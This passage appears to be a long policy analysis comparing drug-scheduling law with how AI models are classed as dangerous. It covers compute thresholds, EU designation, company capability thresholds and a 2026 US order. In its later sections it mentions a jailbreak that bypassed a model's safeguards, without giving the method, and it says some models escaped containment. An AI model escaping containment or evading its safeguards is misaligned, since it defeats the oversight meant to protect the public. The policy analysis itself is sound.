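- certain small chemical groups added to the tail;
- certain small groups added to the central ring;
- a different aromatic ring in place of the second ring;
- a different side chain of the same general type (an acyl group).

Chemists can combine the five changes, so the number of possible drugs grows very fast. Just ten options for each change, plus the choice to leave that part alone, would give 11⁵ − 1, or 161,050, variants. The real lists of options are much longer, and Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years and an Act* (2026) puts the class at up to 24 million chemicals.

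HHS could not evaluate millions of chemicals individually in the three years that an emergency listing can last. Congress can also list drugs itself, without the eight factors or an HHS evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025). Congress extended the temporary order on fentanyl-related substances in 2020 and several times after that. In July 2025, after more than seven years of temporary controls, it made the class listing permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act.

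Supporters of the class listing argue that it removes the reward for inventing a new variant. Prosecutors need to prove only that a drug's structure fits the definition, whereas the 1986 analogue law required them to prove substantial similarity in each case.

When GAO examined the policy in 2021, law enforcement officials told its auditors that the class listing had reduced the incentive to make new variants. Police encounters with variants that the DEA had not listed individually also fell. GAO did not determine the cause, which is hard to isolate partly because China, where many of the chemicals came from, introduced its own class controls in May 2019.

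The main objection is that similar molecules can have very different effects. Naloxone, the medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, differs from the painkiller oxymorphone by one small chemical group. Scientists who opposed a permanent listing argued that the fentanyl family could contain harmless chemicals, or even an antidote. Some federal officials told GAO that scheduling drugs individually made misclassification less likely.

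Prosecutors no longer have to prove what a substance in the class does to the body, so a person caught with a harmless one can receive the same sentence as someone caught with a deadly one. Trafficking ten grams of a mixture containing any of these substances can bring a mandatory minimum sentence of five years.

GAO reported that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure leaves out scientists who never applied because of the cost and delay. The 2025 Act simplified registration for some research.

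Fentanyl and several of its relatives are important medicines, whereas Novichoks reportedly have no peaceful use, so mistakenly listing a whole class does more harm with fentanyl-related drugs than with Novichoks. The class listing was still justified, because waiting for each new variant to kill people was clearly worse, but it should have included a quick way to remove substances that tests show to be harmless. The Biden administration proposed one in 2021, but the 2025 Act left it out.

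### DOI and DOC

The DEA's attempt to list two psychedelics, DOI and DOC, shows how little evidence of human harm a listing can require. Both are chemical relatives of amphetamine that can cause hallucinations lasting many hours, but few people take them. Scientists have used DOI for decades to study a serotonin receptor in the brains of rats and mice because it activates that receptor reliably and is easy to obtain.

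The DEA proposed placing both drugs in Schedule I in April 2022. It withdrew the proposal that August after researchers asked for a hearing, and tried again in December 2023. Its evidence consisted largely of three things:

- Animal tests. Rats trained to recognise a listed psychedelic also responded to DOI and DOC.
- Police seizures. Laboratories had identified DOC hundreds of times since 2005, and DOI only a few dozen times.
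- Reports from users and doctors. People had described their experiences online, and doctors had published a few cases of poisoning with DOC, including a death.

At a hearing in November 2024, researchers working with Students for Sensible Drug Policy, a campaign group, argued that nobody had recorded an overdose death from DOI and that the listing would delay research on depression, pain and addiction. In June 2025 the administrative law judge sided with the DEA on both drugs.

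The DEA had a solid legal case. Under the MDMA ruling, it did not have to wait for widespread harm or weigh the damage to research. It also had a treaty obligation to control DOC, because the UN had put that drug in Schedule I of the 1971 treaty in 2020.

The case for listing DOI is much weaker if one counts the burden on laboratories as well as the drug's dangers. DOI may harm people who take it, but so few do that even a perfect ban would prevent little harm, while the burden is certain. A lighter schedule would make more sense, but the DEA does not use the lighter schedules for drugs without an accepted medical use.

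### The two-part test for medical use

The DEA's five-part test for accepted medical use also kept marijuana in Schedule I, although most states came to allow patients to use it.

In October 2022 President Biden asked HHS and the Justice Department to review marijuana's schedule. HHS replied in August 2023 with the Schedule III recommendation and a new test for accepted medical use:

1. Is there widespread current experience with medical use of the drug by licensed practitioners, working under medical programmes that states have authorised?
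2. Is there some credible scientific support for at least one of those uses?

On the first part, HHS counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend marijuana and more than six million registered patients, across 43 states and other US jurisdictions. On the second, it found credible support for using marijuana to treat pain, nausea and vomiting, and loss of appetite caused by illness. Credible support is a much lower standard than the proof the FDA requires before a company can sell a medicine.

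Schedule I restrictions prevent the trials a drug needs to leave Schedule I. The new test offers a way around this problem by counting the experience doctors gain under state law. It also fits the most natural meaning of "currently accepted medical use in treatment", since a treatment that tens of thousands of practitioners recommend is in some sense accepted.

But the test makes a federal medical finding depend partly on state politics. Voters or legislators can authorise a medical programme before good evidence shows that the drug works, and the programme then helps to satisfy the first part of the test. The second part is supposed to prevent this, but it requires only "some credible scientific support", which is a weak safeguard. The DEA's old objection to anecdotes still applies, because six million patients can be mistaken about why they feel better.

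Kreit describes the disagreement over such undefined terms as a significant divide within the federal government. The Justice Department's lawyers settled it for the time being in April 2024. They found the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and concluded that passing HHS's test was enough, even if a drug failed the five-part test and had no FDA approval. They also advised that the United States could meet its duties under the 1961 treaty with marijuana in Schedule III if the DEA added some restrictions by regulation.

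### From the 2024 proposal to the split of April 2026

Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III in May 2024. The head of the DEA usually signs such proposals, but Garland signed this one, and the text left open whether the DEA agreed. About 43,000 people and organisations sent comments.

A hearing on the evidence was due to start in January 2025. Some participants who supported the change accused the DEA of favouring its opponents and asked the judge to remove the agency as the proposal's defender. The judge refused, but let them appeal to the head of the DEA and paused the hearing in the meantime. The case then stalled for most of the year.

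On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish the move to Schedule III as quickly as possible, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, responded on 22 April 2026 with two measures. One was a final order that immediately moved two kinds of marijuana to Schedule III:

- products containing marijuana that the FDA has approved;
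- marijuana that a business makes or supplies under a state medical licence.

The other measure started a new hearing on whether to move all remaining marijuana, including what shops in many states sell for recreational use, out of Schedule I. That marijuana stays in Schedule I until the process ends.

The final order took effect without a hearing because Blanche used the power to schedule drugs as treaties require, and that power can be used without the usual findings. Officials have mostly used it to add controls. Using it to relax them is legally riskier, and the order already faces a challenge in a federal appeals court. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026), Blanche's order replaced only part of the 2024 proposal.

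As a result, a plant in a licensed medical shop is now in Schedule III, while an identical plant in a recreational shop next door, with the same potential for abuse, is in Schedule I. The order resembles the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons, under which the legality of a chemical depends on what its holder intends to do with it. This is a sensible way to regulate a supply chain, but it fits badly with a law that classifies drugs by their properties.

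US tax law also bars companies that sell Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent and wages. Licensed medical suppliers can avoid that rule under Schedule III, so the industry has a strong financial interest in the change, which explains why companies have lobbied so hard. That interest alone does not show regulatory capture, since HHS based its recommendation on published medical evidence.

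Congress meanwhile changed what counts as marijuana by redefining hemp, the legal form of the cannabis plant. CRS's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* notes that a November 2025 law defines hemp by its total THC instead of one form of THC, starting in November 2026. Products that no longer meet the definition can become controlled substances without any new finding about their dangers.

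### The GAO report of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, while the marijuana case was still open, GAO published a report on the whole US scheduling process. According to Angell (2026), in *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps' As DEA's Marijuana Review Continues*, GAO called on the agencies to improve their policies, including those for evaluating drugs and developing recommendations.

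GAO examined 208 substances on which the DEA had acted between 2020 and 2025 and interviewed DEA and HHS officials. The DEA had to request an HHS evaluation for 95 of the substances, and did so every time. It had published final decisions on 84 of those, and each followed HHS's recommendation. The fullest account of GAO's findings is Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America Was Never Actually Defined* (2026).

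The remaining 113 substances, more than half of the total, did not require an HHS evaluation. US law provides several faster routes, including emergency listing and listing under a treaty. The DEA therefore now usually acts on a drug without the medical review that Congress put at the centre of the 1970 Act.

The perfect agreement on 84 decisions does not refute Marks's argument that law enforcement has taken over the health department's role. The two agencies could have agreed because each judged the evidence independently or because one deferred to the other, as HHS did over MDMA. Many of the substances were probably also close relatives of drugs already on the schedules, which would leave little to disagree about.

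GAO's criticism was that the agencies had not written down how they work:

- The DEA had no policy assigning responsibilities within the division that handles scheduling, for any of the four routes GAO examined.
- The FDA had no written process for its eight-factor analysis. New staff learned it from colleagues.
- The FDA had never defined "potential for abuse", or what makes that potential high.
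- The FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse on how to consult each other was more than forty years old and named offices that no longer existed.

DEA officials answered that the law was clear and that their scientists were well qualified. FDA officials thought drugs differed too much for a single written policy. Both the FDA and the Institute accepted that their agreement was out of date.

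The FDA's answer is partly right, since no formula could weigh the evidence on every drug. But a written procedure can leave room for judgement, as the one for WHO's drug committee does. Without such a procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA treats two drugs alike, and the agency may lose its methods when experienced staff retire.

FDA officials told GAO that the missing definition causes trouble when a drug does not resemble anything on the schedules. Their example was xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl. The FDA took three years to answer the DEA's request for an evaluation, and the DEA had not finished its own review by the spring of 2026. Xylazine was already spreading through the illegal supply during those years, so the delay did more damage than it would have for a rarely used drug.

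### The 2026 hearing and the pending recommendation

The new marijuana hearing took place over eleven days in the summer of 2026, going by the transcripts in DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)*. NORML's *Judge Denies Request To Reopen Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) reports that the DEA admitted only outside participants who opposed the change. A possible justification is that US rules give a hearing to people whom a proposal would harm. But this selection left the DEA, which had fought for decades to keep marijuana in Schedule I, as the only party defending the proposal to move it.

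The opponents then tried to use the GAO report as evidence, and on 29 September the administrative law judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider whether to admit it. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, points out that GAO made no finding about cannabis.

The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) reports that FDA officials told GAO the two-part test was never meant to be the standard. According to Bureaucracy Times, they said that the two tests exist side by side and that FDA approval is the most straightforward way to show an accepted medical use. These statements weaken any claim that HHS had replaced the old test, but they weaken the marijuana proposal much less, because the Justice Department's opinion requires a drug to pass only one of the tests.

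In October Julius admitted the report but refused to hear more witnesses because the record already held over 2,500 pages of testimony. According to NORML, the judge asked the parties whether the gaps GAO had found were "substantial enough to jeopardize the larger process" and whether they affected the marijuana proposal. The DEA answered that the report did not undermine the proposal, while its opponents argued that the procedural failings had done irreparable damage.

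The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November 2026, but the judge, Julius, had not yet issued a recommendation, as Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing Ahead Of Judge's Decision*. Biden had asked for a review more than four years earlier. Julius can only recommend a schedule, and the DEA and the Attorney General make the final decision on the rest of the country's marijuana.

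## 2023 to May 2026: the first thresholds for dangerous AI models

The lawmakers who took up AI in 2023 worried mostly about models that nobody had built yet and so nobody could test. By contrast, a drug is usually on sale before officials list it, and an outbreak already has patients. The lawmakers based their thresholds on how much computation a company will use to train a model, which the company knows in advance. Meanwhile, AI companies began writing their own thresholds based on what a model can do.

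### Why lawmakers started with compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³).

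In its guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission (2025) explains that compute combines the size of a model and the amount of data into one number that is fairly easy to estimate. Companies also know this number early, because they have to reserve the chips before training starts. A regulator can therefore hear about a model before anyone can test it.

A count of training computation is also hard to dispute. Experts may disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but two engineers with the same training records should arrive at similar counts. There is still some room for argument, because companies may choose how they estimate the figure, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. If a company uses one model to generate private training data for another, it must count the computation that generated the data but not the computation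 that trained the first model. A small model that learned from a much larger one can therefore have a low official figure.

The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute is a rough measure of hazard and doesn't indicate who will use the model or for what.

### Four rules and what they triggered

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
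|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (in force August 2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶, for unpublished models | Obtain a licence to export the model's parameters | Never enforced |
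| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force |

No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when President Biden signed the 2023 order. The much lower limit for biological models reflected a worry that a small, specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

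The AI Diffusion Rule treated a model's parameters, or weights, as a controlled technology, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. It exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as private models less powerful than the best public one. The exemption followed the same logic as Wassenaar's criterion on foreign availability. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule.

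SB 53 has lasted longer, partly because it is a statute and requires less. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and that neither state, unlike the EU, can designate a model for its abilities if it was trained with less computation.

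### The EU procedure

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much computation was used to train it. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, from "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

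1. Presumption. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of that part of the Act.
2. Notification. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the figure before the main training run, so a notice may be due before training ends. Each notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.
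3. Duties. The company must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition.
4. Rebuttal. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and must supply the evidence, such as actual or predicted benchmark scores. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission plans to refuse, it must first show the company a draft decision and let it respond.
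5. Designation. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, or one whose developer failed to notify it.
6. Reassessment. Six months after a designation based on a model's capabilities or impact, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider. If the Commission refuses to change its mind, the company must wait another six months before asking again.
7. Publication. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

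The presumption is hard to rebut. The company needs arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and it cannot rely on its safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss weapons still counts if it would be dangerous without the refusals, because the test is about the hazard rather than people's exposure to it. The rule is sensible because a company could otherwise use good safeguards to escape the law and then let them lapse.

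The definition of high-impact capabilities is less satisfactory because it compares models with one another rather than with a level of harm. The Commission confirms that the capability level required will move as models improve. A model that matched the best in 2025 could therefore fall outside the definition by 2027, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. China's promise to drop technologies from its export list once they are no longer advanced has the same flaw.

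### Designation and the scientific panel

For a designation based on capabilities or impact, the Commission considers seven criteria, listed in the European Union's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmark results, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use;
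- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The law presumes that a model has a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The law doesn't assign weights to the criteria, just as US drug law doesn't weight its eight factors. Popularity also counts, as it did for marijuana. The Commission needs to find only "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the top models, so it could in principle designate a mediocre model that very many people use.

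A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, a much lower standard than the "sufficient evidence" in the 1971 drug treaty. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the alert to describe the facts, give reasons and have the support of a simple majority of the panel's members.

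The low standard is reasonable because an alert imposes nothing on the company. It lets the Commission investigate, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. Unlike WHO's Emergency Committees, the panel can raise the alarm without waiting for an official to call a meeting.

A company can get a designation removed faster than in drug law, where the first marijuana petition took 22 years. But its request for reassessment must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that arose after the designation. It cannot use the procedure to argue that the original decision was wrong.

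### What the EU has done so far

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not published a list of models with systemic risk on its AI Act pages or named any designated model there. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no alert or designation. There may still have been some, because the Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it publishes the list.

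Models above 10²⁵ operations are automatically classed as having systemic risk, so they do not need a designation. On 24 August 2026 the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office therefore has a view on which companies the rules cover, and outsiders could check that view if the office published its list.

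The threshold and the procedure have not changed. The Commission's online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, includes a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus but marks no amendments to Articles 51 and 52. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, and can do so without a new law. Its research arm, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has published studies of other possible criteria, including capability and reach.

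Enforcement started slowly. Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, so for ten months there was no panel to send alerts. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The unit that evaluates models then had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In the autumn, the panel helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment.

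Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 under a new name may also have the 2027 deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell, because companies rarely disclose which training run a product came from.

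### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The same number of operations produces more ability every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of using a language model that reaches a given benchmark score may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites this estimate.

The estimate covers the cost of using a model, whereas the legal thresholds count the operations used to train it. Better methods and smaller models reduce both. Cheaper chips reduce only the cost, so the compute needed for a given ability may fall more slowly than the cost. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the required compute fell tenfold a year, then after one year a new model could have that ability without exceeding the EU threshold. If it fell threefold a year, that would take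 about 25 months.

Lawmakers cannot fix this by lowering the threshold at a steady rate, because progress is uneven. *The Price of Progress* also cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. A rate that suited one dangerous ability could be far too fast or too slow for another.

Models that can run on a home computer make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. Designating such a model later cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

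A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies build larger ones. Sexton cites Epoch's counts, in which at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10²⁶. The projections for 2030 are 357 and 239, respectively. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, as US officials did with their limit on computer exports, but they would then exempt models with the abilities that had worried them. Lowering it would cover unusually capable small models, along with many ordinary ones.

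### The case for compute as a first filter

These problems matter less if regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. Suppose companies release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a threshold selects 40 models, including nine of the ten. Regulators can then examine 40 models instead of 1,000 and miss only one dangerous model.

The EU law roughly follows this design. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory introduction, asks for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, and describes individual designation as a complement. Rebuttal is a way to correct false alarms, while individual designation can cover dangerous models that the threshold misses. California's law has neither, so it does not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations until the legislature acts.

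How much a filter's crudeness matters also depends on what the filter triggers. Under the decision rule in the first section, a body can act on weak evidence when a false alarm does little harm. Compute is good enough evidence for making a large company fill in a form or test its model. It was much weaker evidence for requiring the export licences in the AI Diffusion Rule, where a mistake could have made a company lose its foreign customers. The filter will also keep getting worse unless somebody updates it. The EU has not yet changed its compute threshold or visibly used its power to designate a model below it.

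### Capability thresholds in company policies

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so it applies no matter how little computation the model took to train. Companies started publishing such thresholds in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

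The policies mostly work in the same way. A company first describes how its model could contribute to a disaster, then states the ability that this would require. It tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger safeguards if one has it. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. METR's comparison gives these thresholds for weapons:

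| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
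| Microsoft | meaningfully helps an expert with a new threat, or someone with a science education with a known one |

"Significantly" and "meaningful" leave as much to judgement as "high potential for abuse" does in US drug law. Two companies could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

The choice of comparison also matters, because if a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the internet, every model might look like a small step, even if the steps added up to a large one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing with a world without modern AI. Their approach is better than the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which changes as the most advanced models improve.

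The company that built the model also decides whether it has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Both companies use a mix of tests. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered questions on a public biology benchmark.

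### Anthropic's "cannot rule out" decision

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, the first time it had used them. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold in the table, although it had not established this. It had ruled this out for every earlier model.

In one test, people without specialist training drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. This showed that the model helped people write a plan, but not that they could have carried it out in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies. A realistic trial would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous.

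The new protections included filters that block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Most users would not notice them, although the filters could block some legitimate biologists' questions.

"Cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. WHO's experts need sufficient evidence of abuse before they recommend controls on a drug, whereas Anthropic needed sufficient evidence of safety to leave the controls off. The reversal was justified here because even a small chance of a catastrophic biological attack outweighed the fairly small burden of the safeguards, which Anthropic could also relax if later tests were reassuring. OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having high biological capability without definitive evidence that it did.

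The standard has two weaknesses. Anthropic did not state what probability counts as ruling a danger out, so outsiders cannot check whether it applies the same standard to each model. As models improve, it may also soon be impossible to rule the danger out for any advanced model. The standard would then put every new model in the same category and no longer help anyone decide which ones need still stronger controls.

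### How companies have revised their thresholds

A company can change its own policy much more easily than the OPCW's members can change a chemical schedule. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under its framework. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

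Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard eight days before announcing that the standard would apply to Claude Opus 4. The revised standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, since employees who work on a model need access to it, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the original standard.

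In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if the required safeguards were not ready, and introduced regular public reports on risk. Anthropic said that its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold, and that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. Both reasons are plausible, but a promise to stop is meant for situations where stopping puts the company at a disadvantage. No outside body had to approve the change.

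Laws now slightly limit companies' freedom to set their own thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks, comply with their own frameworks, and justify any material change within 30 days. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under both, the company still chooses its own thresholds. The US government first set its own capability threshold in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409.

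## June to December 2026: the US government starts to designate AI models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a category called the "covered frontier model", which officials define with a secret test of hacking ability. Developers could choose whether to take part. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law, without using the new category.

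### The text of the order

The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to build the system. They were the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (the Pentagon), which acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The system works like this:

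1. Benchmark. Officials develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. Threshold. The NSA Director, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model should count as a covered frontier model.
3. Request. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. Access. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
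5. Early users. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order is unclear about whether the NSA Director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The 30 days run until the release to trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer.

An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier text, and that he told reporters nothing should get in the way of the US lead over China.

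The order directs officials, where appropriate, to help federal agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities use covered models to defend their computers. Designation under the order therefore also helps some users get access, whereas most designations in drug or weapons law only restrict it.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that Trump could not have created such a system by order alone, because it would have needed an existing statute or a new one. The clause applies only to its own section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under export law.

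### What the order leaves out

The only danger the order names is cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The benchmark measures hazard, since it tests what a model can do and not who will use it. The order does not specify whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on or off, which can greatly change the result.

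There are some good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of the abilities that worry the NSA might interest attackers. Western governments kept quiet about Novichoks for a similar reason. But officials could describe the kind of ability they are looking for without publishing the questions, as the European Union does with its seven criteria.

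The order provides no appeal, and Section 5(c) rules out any right a company could enforce in court. The lack of recourse matters less than it would for a drug, because a developer that disagrees with a designation can decline to give the government access. It matters much more if officials respond to a refusal by using other powers.

The order has no procedure for delisting either, whereas the EU's AI Act lets a company ask for a reassessment. Officials must "maintain" the benchmark, which presumably allows them to update it, but the order sets no date for reviewing the threshold. The fixed limits on computer exports became outdated as technology improved quickly.

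### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. The company therefore offered it only to selected partners for cyber defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with much stronger safeguards.

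| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
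| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. After a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026), citing a source familiar with the company, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

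The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

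### The government's case

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The fullest public account came the next day from David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak (Fortune, 2026). By his account, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware.

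Anthropic's own statements support much of this case. The company had warned that Mythos-class abilities were dangerous in the wrong hands, and Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. It also accepted that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. When a credible company reported a hole in the safeguards, officials could not know within an afternoon how large it was.

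Waiting was also risky, because criminals or foreign spies could have used the model to break into a bank or a power grid, and withdrawing it later would not have undone the damage. The decision rule in the first section supports acting on weak evidence when missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm, especially if the control is temporary. A private letter also avoided drawing attackers' attention to the jailbreak, at least until Anthropic announced the shutdown.

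The government could reasonably answer the complaint that it should have trusted Anthropic's tests by pointing to the company's large financial interest in keeping Fable on sale. According to Sacks, officials first offered Anthropic the choice of repairing Fable or withdrawing it voluntarily, and when it refused, they had to either accept its word or use their legal powers.

### Anthropic's case

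Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known software flaws. Before the launch, the company's teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

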